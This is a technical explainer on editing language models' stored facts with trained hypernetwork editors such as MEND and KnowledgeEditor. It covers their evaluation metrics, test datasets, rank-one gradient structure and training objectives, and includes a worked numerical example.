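# Model editing with trained editors: how hypernetworks change a neural network and what their edits explain

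## What a trained editor is and what is asked of it

Model editing means changing a trained neural network's outputs for particular inputs without retraining the whole network. Most of the work concerns language models, which learn facts during training and retain them after they become outdated. One way to edit a model is with a trained editor, a small neural network that takes a correction as input and computes a change to the larger network's weights.

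*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with T5-small, a question answering model. When asked "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", the model answered Theresa May, who had left office in 2019. After an edit with the answer Boris Johnson (correct at the time), the model gave the new name. It also gave the new name for "Who is the UK PM?", a wording the editor had never received, and still named Narendra Modi as prime minister of India. Another edit in the same set made the model name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as the president of Mexico, but the model then wrongly named him as the vice president too.

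A good edit has to change the model's answer to a question, change it for other wordings of that question, and leave other answers alone. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) had already set out the first and third requirements, called reliability and locality, and added that an edit should take little time and memory.

It is not obvious how far an edit should reach. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit changes. The scope of the Boris Johnson edit includes the question of which country he is prime minister of, and the claim that Theresa May is the UK prime minister, which is now false. Most of the standard tests check only rephrasings of the edited input.

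### Terms

The *target network* is the trained model whose weights someone wants to change. Many of those weights are in *linear layers*. A linear layer multiplies its input vector $u$ by a weight matrix $W$ and outputs $v = Wu$. Editing researchers call $u$ the key and $v$ the value. An *edit request* is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input and $y$ is the output the target network should give for $x$ after the edit.

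The target network assigns a probability $p_W(y \mid x)$ to the requested output. The usual *loss* is $-\log p_W(y \mid x)$, which is large when that probability is small. The *gradient* of the loss has one number per weight, which is how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Moving every weight slightly against its gradient therefore makes the requested output more likely. Fine-tuning repeats this step.

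*Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) defines a *hypernetwork* as a neural network that predicts the parameters of another network. Trained editors are hypernetworks that predict a *weight change* to add to an existing matrix in the target network, which is easier than producing a new matrix. The editor's own weights are trained on a large collection of example edits, while the target network stays unchanged.

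### Three measures, and the names that go with them

Tan, Zhang and Fu (2024), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, give the cleanest definitions. (Their method, MALMEN, dates from 2023.) Suppose someone applies $m$ edit requests $(x_i, y_i)$ and the edited weights are $\tilde W$. Let $E(x_i, y_i)$ be the pairs equivalent to request $i$, such as rephrasings with the same answer, and let $U(x_i, y_i)$ be all the other pairs. Then

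$$\mathrm{ES} = P_{(x,y)\sim (x_i,y_i)_{i=1}^m}\left[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} p_{\tilde W}(y' \mid x)\right]$$

$$\mathrm{GS} = P_{(x^e,y^e)\sim \bigcup_i E(x_i,y_i)}\left[\,y^e = \arg\max_{y} p_{\tilde W}(y \mid x^e)\right]$$

$$\mathrm{LS} = P_{(x^u,y^u)\sim \bigcap_i U(x_i,y_i)}\left[\,y^u = \arg\max_{y} p_{\tilde W}(y \mid x^u)\right]$$

The argmax picks the edited network's most probable answer, so each measure is the share of these answers that are right. *Edit success* (ES) is this share over the requests themselves, *generalization* (GS) over the equivalent inputs, and *locality* (LS) over inputs unrelated to any of the requests.

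A low LS does not necessarily mean that the edits did damage, because the answer $y^u$ comes from the test data and the unedited network may never have given it. If the network gave a wrong answer to an unrelated question before the edit and still gives the same answer afterward, it scores nothing for that question. Tan and colleagues report an LS of 25.1% for their editor after 8,192 edits to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. But GPT-J scores only 27.0% with no edits, on a similar measure with different questions, according to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sharma and colleagues, 2022). De Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the edited network's predictions with the original network's, so an edit with no side effects scores 100%.

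MEND, the editor from the 2021 paper by Mitchell and colleagues, has two measures of its own, one of which, "edit success", averages over the request and its rephrasings. If an editor gets every request right and half of the rephrasings, MALMEN's measures give it an ES of 1.0 and a GS of 0.5. MEND's edit success would be 0.75 if each request had one rephrasing, and 0.55 if each had nine. MEND and MALMEN numbers with the same name are therefore not comparable.

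MEND's other measure is drawdown, the damage an edit does to the model's other behavior, measured as the fall in accuracy or the rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text). This term also has several definitions. Sinitsin and colleagues define it as the average absolute change in test error after an edit. Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, divide the fall in accuracy by the original accuracy. If a model's accuracy falls from 25% to 24%, drawdown is 0.01 under MEND's definition and 0.04 under the survey's.

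| What it measures | KnowledgeEditor (2021) | MEND (2021) | MEMIT (2022) | MALMEN (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered as asked | success rate | edit success (with rephrasings) | efficacy | editing success, ES |
| Rephrasings answered as asked | equivalence accuracy | edit success (with requests) | paraphrase | generalization success, GS |
| Other answers unharmed | retain accuracy, performance deterioration | drawdown | specificity | locality success, LS |

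### The test data

One of the three data sets that recur in these experiments is zsRE (short for zero-shot relation extraction), which contains questions about named things, such as what the Sun Public License is named after. To turn it into editing data, De Cao and colleagues trained BART, a text-to-text model, to answer the questions, and took each new "correct" answer from the lower-ranked candidates on BART's own list. They made rephrasings by back-translation, which means translating a question into another language and back. The resulting split has 244,173 questions for training and 27,644 for validation. zsRE also has paraphrases by human writers, and the editor scored higher on those than on the machine-made ones. De Cao and colleagues suggest this is probably because back-translation sometimes garbles the question or changes its meaning. If so, generalization figures on machine-made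 rephrasings are a little too low.

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset of claims from Wikipedia, each with a verdict of true or false. An edit request reverses the verdict. FEVER's editing split has 104,996 claims for training and 10,444 for validation. Natural Questions is a question-answering dataset that mostly serves as the source of unrelated inputs. Mitchell and colleagues used it that way for their largest question-answering models, and Tan and colleagues did so for all of theirs.

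Many of these requests ask for a false answer. They are suitable for testing whether an editor can change an answer, but they differ from repairing real mistakes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists as a weakness of the whole approach that editors that learn from synthetic requests generalize only to a limited degree to realistic errors. The experiments with MEMIT and MALMEN on zsRE use true answers, which the network may already give. Before editing, GPT-J gave the requested answer to 26.4% of the zsRE questions that Meng and colleagues selected, so an edit success of 50% in that setting is a much smaller achievement than the same figure on false answers.

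### Why fine-tuning on one example falls short

The obvious way to make an edit is to fine-tune the target network on the single request until its answer changes, but the loss then covers only that one input. A weight change that works only for the exact wording of the request and breaks many other answers can have the same loss as one that also works for rephrasings and preserves unrelated answers.

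De Cao and colleagues tested fine-tuning with up to 100 gradient steps per edit. On FEVER, fine-tuning all layers reversed the verdict every time and carried over to 96% of rephrasings, but it flipped 13% of the verdicts on other claims. Fine-tuning only the first layer preserved 99% of the other verdicts, but the edit carried over to only 42% of rephrasings. On zsRE, where the output is free text, fine-tuning all layers changed about a third of the network's other answers. Their trained editor, KnowledgeEditor, preserved almost 99% of the other FEVER verdicts and carried the edit over to 95% of rephrasings when its training included rephrasings.

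One attempted fix for fine-tuning, proposed by Zhu and colleagues in 2020, caps how far the weights may move. In De Cao's tests on zsRE with all layers, the cap raised the share of answers kept from 68% to 96%, but one edit in five failed outright. Another attempted fix adds a penalty for changing the network's answers on its old training data, which requires that data for every edit. In tests on GPT-J by Mitchell and colleagues, the penalty cut MEND-style edit success from 0.80 to 0.36 and hardly improved perplexity.

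Fine-tuning is still competitive in some settings. On T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters, it reached an edit success of 0.87 in the same paper, against 0.89 for MEND. With 10,000 zsRE edits made at once on GPT-J, Meng and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning answered 69.6% of the requests correctly and MEND 19.4%. The second comparison is somewhat unfair because, as Tan and colleagues point out, that version of MEND had been trained to make only one edit at a time. The case against fine-tuning is strongest for single corrections, the task trained editors started with.

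### Editing without a trained editor

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing, 2022) computes its weight change directly. It edits one layer of the network, chosen using causal tracing, a test of which internal states carry a fact towards the output. It solves for a change to that layer's weight matrix that ties the subject of the fact to the new answer.

MEMIT, Meng and colleagues' successor to ROME, spreads the change over a range of layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). In each layer, it solves a least-squares problem to store all the new associations while disturbing the old ones as little as possible. This lets it insert thousands of facts at once.

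SERAC (Mitchell et al., 2022) stores edit requests in an external memory instead of changing the target network's weights. For each new input, a small classifier estimates whether any stored edit applies. If one does, a second small model produces the output from the edit and the input. Otherwise, the target network produces it as usual.

Mitchell and Lin had built MEND only a year before their group developed SERAC to address problems with trained editors. The group found that weight changes computed from a gradient were poor at distinguishing facts that follow from an edit from facts that only resemble it, and that they failed when there were many edits. A trained editor also works only with the network it was trained on. In their survey, Yang and colleagues note that the success of methods like SERAC depends on the classifier, which needs many unrelated examples to learn when an edit doesn't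 apply. They also warn that the layers ROME and MEMIT change may hold other knowledge, which an edit can affect.

### From editable networks to separate editors

The line of work that leads to trained editors began by training the target network itself. Sinitsin and colleagues kept ordinary gradient descent as the means of editing and asked for a network on which it would work well. In each training step they take a sample edit, apply up to $k$ gradient steps for it, and look at the edited copy that results. The training objective is

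$$\mathcal{L}_{base}(\theta) + c_{edit}\,\mathcal{L}_{edit}(\theta) + c_{loc}\,\mathcal{L}_{loc}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights before the edit. The first term is the network's normal task. The second is positive as long as the edit has not succeeded within $k$ steps. The third measures how far the edited copy's output probabilities have drifted from the original's on ordinary inputs, and the two constants set how much each demand weighs. Gradient steps are themselves differentiable, so one can trace the outcome of the edit back through them and adjust $\theta$ to make the next edit go better.

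They tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with edits that gave test images random labels. In a normally trained network, the best of the gradient methods they tried shifted the test error by an average of 1.77 percentage points per edit. After the special training, the shift was 0.86 points, and the network's error before any edit stayed at 6.3%. Training took about 2.5 times as long, which may be tolerable for an image classifier but is a heavy demand for a large language model, because the owner has to retrain the model before making the first edit. Mitchell and colleagues could not fit the procedure into memory for models with 2.7 billion parameters or more.

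KnowledgeEditor and MEND, both from 2021, kept the two extra demands (the edit must succeed and other behavior must not change) but trained a separate network to meet them. The target network stays unchanged until someone requests an edit. Both editors learn to turn the fine-tuning gradient into a better weight change. MALMEN kept MEND's editor network but changed how the edits are combined, which raised the number of simultaneous edits to 16,384 on GPT-J. The target networks in these papers are all small by 2026 standards.

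In all these papers, the editor is meant to change a network's behaviour. De Cao and colleagues found that their editor's weight changes clustered in a few parts of the network, and they proposed also using the editor as a probe to show which parts have to be changed to alter a fact. This second use needs a different kind of evidence. An edit works as a repair if the network gives the right answers afterwards, even if the editor changed parts that did not produce the old answer. It can help explain the network's behaviour only if the parts it changed did produce that answer.

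## How one correction becomes a weight change

MEND's way of turning a gradient into a weight change is the easiest to follow, and some editors published in 2026 still use it.

The target networks are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass one vector per token through a stack of blocks. Each block contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which in the models MEND edits is two linear layers with a simple nonlinear function between them. MEND changes the weight matrices of these layers in the last two or three blocks.

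For a request such as the Boris Johnson edit, the procedure of Mitchell and colleagues has five steps:

1. Run the request through the target network and store the key $u$ that enters each editable layer.
2. Compute the loss for the requested answer.
3. Back-propagate the loss, which means working out its gradient layer by layer from the output back towards the input. At each editable layer, store the value gradient $\delta$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output $v$.
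4. Pass $u$ and $\delta$ to the editor. It returns two new vectors of the same sizes, a pseudo-key $\tilde u$ and a pseudo-gradient $\tilde\delta$.
5. Multiply these into a matrix and subtract it from the layer's weights:

$$\tilde W = W - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^{\top}$$

Training sets a separate step size $\alpha$ for each layer. The edit takes one forward pass and one backward pass, whereas fine-tuning may have to repeat both many times.

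### Why two vectors are enough

A weight matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns has $d^2$ weights, so its gradient has $d^2$ entries. For a single token, though, two vectors of length $d$ contain everything in that gradient. The layer computes $v_i = \sum_j W_{ij}u_j$, so the weight $W_{ij}$ affects only the output $v_i$, and it does so in proportion to $u_j$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i u_j, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla_W L = \delta u^{\top}.$$

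The outer product $\delta u^{\top}$ is a rank-one matrix, which means every row is a multiple of $u$. The editor can take $u$ and $\delta$ as input instead of the full gradient without losing any information.

Mitchell and colleagues mention models with $d \approx 10^4$, where the gradient of one matrix has 100 million entries and the two vectors that form it have 20,000 in total. Even a linear editor that maps the full gradient to the two vectors of a rank-one change would need $2d^3$ parameters, or two trillion, to edit one matrix. That is about 180 times the size of T5-XXL, the largest model in their experiments. With a bottleneck of 100 numbers, the linear map would still need about 10 billion parameters. An editor that takes in the gradient's two vectors instead, with a bottleneck of the same width, needs about 8 million.

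Most requests have more than one token, so the gradient is a sum of outer products, one for each token, $\sum_j \delta_j u_j^{\top}$. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) proved in *Backward Lens* that the rank of this sum, meaning the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it, is at most the number of tokens. MEND passes each token's pair of vectors through the editor separately and adds up the results, so the final weight change can have a rank of 10 or even 100. It uses the same sum for several edits at once, which works poorly for large batches. In MALMEN, Tan and colleagues normally store the two vectors only for the tokens at which the network outputs the answer.

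Katz and colleagues also worked out what the two vectors contain. If we ignore some normalization steps, the value gradient at the top of the network is a weighted sum of the vocabulary's token vectors. Each token's weight is its current probability, except that the requested token's weight is its probability minus one. This is the only negative weight, so subtracting the gradient pushes the output towards the requested token and away from the others. Because transformer blocks add their outputs to a running total, this vector can also pass directly back to earlier blocks.

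Katz and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes a model complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". The key at an MLP's first matrix, translated into vocabulary, represents the word "team". A gradient step adds copies of this key to the first matrix or subtracts them from it, and moves the output of the second matrix towards "Paris". They call this "imprint and shift". An editor that receives a key and a value gradient therefore has a compact record of the context in which the layer produced its output and of the direction that output should move.

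### A worked example

Take a network that consists of one linear layer with two inputs and two outputs. Its weight matrix $W$ is the identity, so the output always equals the input. The edited input has the key $u = (1,2)$, and the output should become $(3,2)$. If the loss is half the squared error, the value gradient is the current output minus the wanted one:

$$\delta = (1,2) - (3,2) = (-2,0), \qquad \delta u^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & -4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

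A plain gradient step of size 0.2 gives

$$\tilde W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - 0.2\begin{pmatrix} -2 & -4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new matrix turns $(1,2)$ into $(3,2)$, as requested. But it also turns an unrelated input, $(2,0)$, into $(2.8,0)$, when the output should have stayed $(2,0)$.

Now suppose an editor receives the same $u$ and $\delta$ and returns the pseudo-key $(0,2)$ and the pseudo-gradient $(-5,0)$. With a step size of 0.1,

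$$\tilde W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - 0.1\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -10 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix also turns $(1,2)$ into $(3,2)$, and it leaves $(2,0)$ where it was.

To see why, consider what the weight change does to any other key $u'$. It shifts the layer's output by

$$-\alpha\,\tilde\delta\,(\tilde u^{\top}u').$$

The pseudo-gradient sets the direction of the shift, and the number in brackets, which measures the overlap between the pseudo-key and $u'$, sets its size. In a plain gradient step, the pseudo-key is the key $(1,2)$, which overlaps with $(2,0)$ because both have a nonzero first entry. The editor's pseudo-key sets the first entry to zero and keeps the second, which is nonzero only in the edited input.

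The table adds two more inputs and shows how far each change moves the first entry of the output.

| Key | Role | Gradient step | Editor's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | edited input | +2 | +2 |
| (2, 0) | unrelated input | +0.8 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | rephrasing of the edited input | +1.6 | +2 |
| (0, 1) | another unrelated input | +0.8 | +1 |

The rephrasing does better with the editor because it shares the second entry with the edited input and now gets the full shift. The unrelated input in the last row does worse for the same reason. So $(0,2)$ is a good pseudo-key only if the second entry separates inputs that should change from inputs that should not.

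The editor has to make this choice without access to the unrelated inputs, because at the time of the edit it receives only $u$ and $\delta$. Its training penalizes weight changes that fail to carry over to a rephrasing or that alter the model's output on an unrelated input. Over many examples, the editor can learn which parts of a key distinguish the edited input and which parts are common to most inputs.

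An editor that changes only this layer cannot handle some cases. The layer is linear, so an input with the key $(2,4)$, twice the edited key, will always get twice the shift. If a question that should keep its answer has nearly the same key as the edited question, the edit has to separate them at another layer.

### Inside MEND's editor

The editor joins the key and the value gradient into one long vector $z$, after normalizing both. It then computes

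$$h = z + \sigma\big(s_1 \odot (U_1V_1z + b) + o_1\big)$$

$$g(z) = h + \sigma\big(s_2 \odot (U_2V_2h) + o_2\big)$$

and cuts the result $g(z)$ into the pseudo-key and the pseudo-gradient. Here $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Joining the vectors lets each half of the output depend on both halves of the input. For example, two requests can contain the same question but specify different answers. Their keys are the same while the network processes the question, but their value gradients differ, so the editor can return a different pseudo-key for each.

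The learned matrices $U_1V_1$ and $U_2V_2$ are each the product of a tall, narrow matrix $U$ and a short, wide matrix $V$, so $V$ compresses the long vector to a few numbers and $U$ expands them again. This keeps the editor's size proportional to $d$. These matrices can also use one entry of the key to change another, which a rule that only rescales each entry can't do.

The terms "$z\,+$" and "$h\,+$" are residual connections, so each block learns only what to add to its input. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so in these equations a block can raise an entry or leave it unchanged, but not lower it. The editor can still make a positive entry less important by raising the others and using a smaller step size. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the scale after the ReLU, where a negative scale can lower entries too.

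Several layers share one editor, so each layer has its own scales $s$ and offsets $o$ to adapt the shared editor to it, which adds few parameters. The lengths of $u$ and $\delta$ depend on the shape of the weight matrix, so MEND trains one set of $U$, $V$ and $b$ for each shape. The MLPs in these transformers use weight matrices of two shapes. The first matrix expands the vector, typically to four times its length, and the second shrinks it back, so two sets are enough for any number of blocks.

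Mitchell and colleagues tested the effect of sharing editors across layers on a small language model, distilGPT-2, using edits meant to make it continue a Wikipedia passage with ten given tokens. MEND's edit success was 0.86 both with sharing and with a separate editor for every layer. Perplexity rose by 0.225 with sharing and 0.195 without it. Sharing therefore worsened the results only slightly, at least on a model of this size.

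### Starting from the gradient

Before training, MEND sets $U_1$ and $U_2$ to zero and fills $V_1$ and $V_2$ with random numbers. The products $U_1V_1$ and $U_2V_2$ are then zero, so both blocks add nothing and the editor returns its input unchanged. If the $V$ matrices were also zero, the products would stay at zero throughout training, because the gradient for each factor is proportional to the other factor. With this setup, training starts from something close to an ordinary gradient step and improves on it, instead of starting from random weight changes.

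MEND's weight change differs from an ordinary gradient step partly because MEND normalizes the keys and value gradients. Their sizes can differ by several orders of magnitude, which slows the editor's training, so MEND subtracts each entry's average over the training edits and divides by its standard deviation.

Normalization alone can do part of the editor's work. Suppose that in the worked example the two key entries average 1 and 0 over the training edits, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that the gradient entries average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Normalization then turns the key $(1,2)$ into $(0,2)$ and the value gradient $(-2,0)$ into $(-5,0)$. The editor returned the same vectors above, so an untrained MEND with a step size of 0.1 would make the same edit. Subtracting the average removes what most keys have in common. Real keys have thousands of entries and can overlap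 in ways that an average doesn't capture, so the learned matrices have to handle the remaining overlap.

In the distilGPT-2 test, edit success fell from 0.86 to 0.02 without normalization, and to 0.27 when all the editor's matrices started from random numbers. Either change also made training take about ten times as long. On zsRE questions with BART, a much easier test, the same changes reduced edit success only from above 0.99 to 0.97 and 0.94, respectively.

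Mitchell and colleagues also tried editors that rewrite only one of the two vectors. On distilGPT-2, rewriting only the key gave an edit success of 0.63 and raised perplexity by 0.559. Rewriting only the value gradient gave 0.80 and raised perplexity by 0.445, compared with a rise of 0.225 for the full editor. The worked example is therefore a little misleading, because all of its improvement comes from the key. In a real network, the direction in which a layer's output moves also affects what later layers do with it. On zsRE, the reduced editors scored within about a percentage point of the full one, but this reflects how easy that test is more than how good the editors are.

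### KnowledgeEditor's mask and offset

KnowledgeEditor takes in the request as text. De Cao and colleagues join the question, the network's current answer and the requested answer into one string and feed it to a bidirectional LSTM, a type of network that processes a text one token at a time, in both directions, and keeps a running summary. A further small network turns the summary into a single vector. From this vector, five more small networks compute four vectors and a number $\eta$ for each weight matrix. The weight change is

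$$\Delta W = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\eta)\cdot\big(M \odot \nabla_W L + B\big), \qquad M = a\,c^{\top}, \quad B = b\,e^{\top}.$$

The vectors $a$ and $b$ have positive entries that add up to 1, while $c$ and $e$ can contain any numbers. $M$ is a mask that multiplies each entry of the gradient by its own factor. $B$ is an offset, which can change weights whose gradient is zero. The sigmoid turns $\eta$ into a gate between 0 and 1, and a gate near 0 leaves the whole matrix almost unchanged. The editor therefore controls which matrices change, so nobody has to select the layers beforehand.

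In one of their examples, a BART model answered "Namibia" when asked for the capital of Namibia. After an edit with the answer "Windhoek", it answered correctly both the original question and "How is Namibia's capital city called?". It still answered "Moscow" for Russia, and that answer's score changed only from −0.55 to −0.56.

This design depends on the gradient, even though the editor never receives it as an input. De Cao and colleagues note that a version without the gradient "converges far too slowly". Unlike the text of the request, the gradient directly indicates which of the network's millions of weights affect the answer.

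### What each design can express

KnowledgeEditor's formula looks very different from MEND's, but for a single token the two are close relatives. The gradient is then $\delta u^{\top}$, and multiplying it by the mask gives

$$(a\,c^{\top}) \odot (\delta u^{\top}) = (a \odot \delta)(c \odot u)^{\top}.$$

The mask therefore also produces a pseudo-gradient and a pseudo-key, by rescaling the entries of the original vectors. With $a = (0.5, 0.5)$, $c = (0,-1)$, no offset and a gate of 0.5, it produces the same weight change as the MEND-style editor in the worked example.

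One difference between KnowledgeEditor and MEND is their input. KnowledgeEditor doesn't receive the key, so to drop the key's first entry it has to work out $c = (0,-1)$ from the words of the request. Mitchell and colleagues consider this translation from text to weights one of KnowledgeEditor's main difficulties, and add that the right way to do it may vary from problem to problem. MEND's inputs are already in the coordinates of the layer it has to change.

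KnowledgeEditor also applies the same mask to every token, whereas MEND can keep one part of the key at the token "UK" and a different part at "minister". A mask can only make existing entries larger or smaller, or flip their sign. If an entry of the key is zero, only the offset can add a value there, and each matrix gets a single rank-one offset however long the request is. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that the rank-one limit is why KnowledgeEditor did badly at producing ten-token continuations, where its edit success on distilGPT-2 was 0.25 against MEND's 0.86. But the limit applies only to the mask and the offset. A masked gradient can still have as high a rank as the gradient itself, so the use of a single mask for all tokens seems the more likely cause. They didn't test the two explanations separately.

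KnowledgeEditor also has an advantage: it uses the same summary of the request to guide the changes to all the matrices, so it can put the whole edit in one place for one kind of fact and somewhere else for another. MEND computes the change to each layer from that layer's vectors alone. These changes are still related because the value gradients all come from the same loss, but no part of the editor compares the layers to determine how to divide the edit among them.

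KnowledgeEditor performed far worse than MEND on large models. In tests by Mitchell and colleagues on four models with 2.7 to 11 billion parameters, KnowledgeEditor's edit success was at most 0.04, while MEND's was between 0.81 and 0.89. On the two small models that De Cao and colleagues had used, KnowledgeEditor reached 0.95 and 0.98, close to MEND's scores. The comparison on large models is not entirely fair, because every method had to edit the same MLP matrices in the last blocks, so KnowledgeEditor could not make the change elsewhere. This restriction probably doesn't explain a drop to nearly zero, but it may explain part of it.

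### Several steps instead of one

Both editors can make an edit in a single step, but that step is sometimes too small or slightly wrong. Since the gradient depends on the current weights, one can recompute it after the first change and apply the editor again. When De Cao and colleagues repeated KnowledgeEditor's step until the answer changed, the success rate on zsRE rose from 94.7% to 99.2%, while the share of other answers that stayed the same fell from 98.7% to 97.8%.

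KnowledgeEditor was originally trained to make its edit in a single step. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) repeat the step during training as well. They treat KnowledgeEditor as a learned optimizer, which replaces the fixed rule that fine-tuning uses to turn gradients into weight changes, and train it to reach the requested answer through several small changes. Together with harder training data, this markedly raised the success rate and did less damage to other answers. *EMSEdit* (2025) takes a similar approach with editors that transform gradients, training a hypernetwork to use the gradients from several rounds of back-propagation. Each extra step requires another forward and backward pass.

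### Later editors on the same plan

MEND's design has needed few changes for newer models. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses it on models that take images as well as text, with the same joined input, shared low-rank matrices and layer-specific scales and offsets. Some of these models, such as Gemma-3, have MLPs with a third matrix, which controls how much of the signal gets through. The editor changes only the other two, which expand and shrink the vector.

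Other work has changed the editor's input. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) takes the gradient from a plain sentence, such as "Keir Starmer was elected prime minister of the UK", instead of a question and its answer. The loss then covers every token of the sentence, and a user can supply a new fact without first turning it into a question. Like KnowledgeEditor, *HyperEdit* (2025) starts from text. Its hypernetwork encodes an instruction for rewriting a text and produces low-rank weights suited to that instruction. However, it is meant to make a model better at revising documents, not to correct what the model says about the world.

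Wang and colleagues' HiEdit addresses MEND's lack of coordination between layers by adding a second hypernetwork. This hypernetwork receives the keys and value gradients from all the editable layers and scores each layer for the current request. Only the highest-scoring layers are edited, which in the main experiments means half of them. The editor for each chosen layer can be the same as MEND's. KnowledgeEditor's gates could also select layers separately for each request in 2021, but they used the wording of the request, while HiEdit uses the network's own keys and gradients.

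## Training the editor: data, losses and choice of layers

Before training, MEND's editor amounts to a gradient step on normalized vectors. Its behavior after training depends on the example edits, the loss that scores them and the layers it may change.

### The training loop

Each training example has three parts: an edit request, a rephrasing and an unrelated input. In one example from Mitchell and colleagues, the request is the question "Which continent is Mount Andrews on?" with the answer "South America". The rephrasing is "In which continent is Mount Andrews located?", and the unrelated input is a question about a character from the British soap opera *EastEnders*. A training step goes like this:

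1. The editor computes a weight change from the request, and the training program applies it to the target network.
2. The edited network processes the rephrasing. The first loss is large if "South America" is still an improbable answer.
3. The edited network and the original network both process the unrelated question. The second loss measures how much their output probabilities differ.
4. The program computes the gradient of the combined loss with respect to the editor's weights and adjusts them slightly.
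5. It undoes the edit and moves on to the next example.

Training uses the rephrasing and the unrelated question only to score the editor's edits, so the editor doesn't need them afterward. MEND's loss doesn't include the original wording of the request, presumably because an edit that works for a new wording will usually work for the original too.

In step 4, the gradient runs from the edited network's outputs through the weight change to the editor and can stop there. In Sinitsin and colleagues' method, it has to continue through the editing step to the target network's original weights, which requires gradients of gradients and much more memory.

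### Weighing an edit against its side effects

MEND's two losses are

$$L_e = -\log p_{\tilde W}(y' \mid x'), \qquad L_{loc} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_W(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\,\|\,p_{\tilde W}(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\big),$$

where $(x', y')$ is the rephrasing with its answer and $x_{loc}$ is the unrelated input. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it gets large if $q$ gives little probability to an output that is likely under $p$. Since $p$ is the original network's distribution and not the truth, the loss protects the network's wrong answers as much as its right ones.

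The editor minimizes $c_e L_e + L_{loc}$, with $c_e = 0.1$ in all of MEND's experiments. Suppose an edit raises the probability of the requested answer on the rephrasing from 50% to 90%. This lowers $L_e$ by 0.59, or 0.059 after weighting. Suppose also that the original network gave an unrelated claim a 90% chance of being true. If the edit lowers that chance to 80%, $L_{loc}$ is 0.037, so the edit still reduces the total loss. If the edit lowers it to 60%, $L_{loc}$ is 0.226, so the edit raises the total loss and training discourages it. With $c_e = 1$, both edits would reduce the loss.

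The divergence is easy to compute exactly for a fact-checking model with two possible verdicts, but for free text it would require a sum over every possible answer. Mitchell and colleagues therefore compare the two networks' next-token probabilities only along the answer given in the dataset.

KnowledgeEditor's training objective has the same two ingredients, but De Cao and colleagues minimize one of them subject to a bound on the other:

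$$\min_\phi \sum_{\hat x \in P_x} L(\tilde W; \hat x, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(W, \tilde W) \le m.$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the editor's weights, $P_x$ contains the request and any rephrasings, $L$ is the loss for the requested answer $y$, and $C$ is the KL divergence on other inputs. The margin $m$ is the largest divergence allowed. Problems of this form are hard to solve directly, so De Cao and colleagues use Lagrangian relaxation, which turns the bound into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

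$$\min_\phi \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L + \lambda\,(C - m).$$

During training, $\lambda$ rises while the divergence is above the margin and falls while it is below. MEND's weighting is equivalent to fixing $\lambda$ at 10.

A bound lets one specify how much damage is acceptable, instead of having to choose how to weigh damage against success. De Cao and colleagues criticize the earlier method of Sinitsin and colleagues because it penalizes a network for drifting but doesn't forbid it. However, a particular edit can still exceed De Cao and colleagues' own bound, because the program estimates the divergence from a sample of inputs and uses one $\lambda$ for all edits.

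The right margin also depends on the task. If it starts too small, training may never converge. De Cao and colleagues begin with a loose margin and multiply it by 0.8 whenever the editor succeeds on more than 90% of validation edits. The margin shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001 on FEVER and from 0.001 to 0.00001 on zsRE. MEND works with one constant for every task, which favors the simpler form, though neither paper tests both objectives on the same editor.

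The quantity being bounded seems to matter more than the form of the bound. De Cao and colleagues also trained a version of KnowledgeEditor that limited the size of the weight change instead of the change in outputs. It made 99.1% of the requested edits on both datasets and carried them over to at least 97% of the rephrasings. But it preserved only 47% of the other answers on zsRE and 45% of the other verdicts on FEVER, where guessing at random between the two possible verdicts would have preserved about half.

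### Where the examples come from

The requested answer should be of the kind the question asks for, such as a person if the question asks for a head of state. This is why De Cao and colleagues took the answers for zsRE from BART's own lower-ranked candidates, which mostly fit the question. The answers don't have to be true. In one example from Mitchell and colleagues, the requested birthplace for Ursula K. Le Guin is Addis Ababa, although she was born in Berkeley, California. An editor can still learn from this how to change a person's birthplace, and false answers are easy to produce in large numbers. Mitchell and colleagues also report that MEND reliably corrected real errors, but they checked this only informally.

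For FEVER, De Cao and colleagues always request the opposite of the network's verdict, while Mitchell and colleagues choose the requested verdict at random. In about half of MEND's FEVER requests, the network therefore already gives the requested verdict, so an unedited network would have an edit success of around 0.5.

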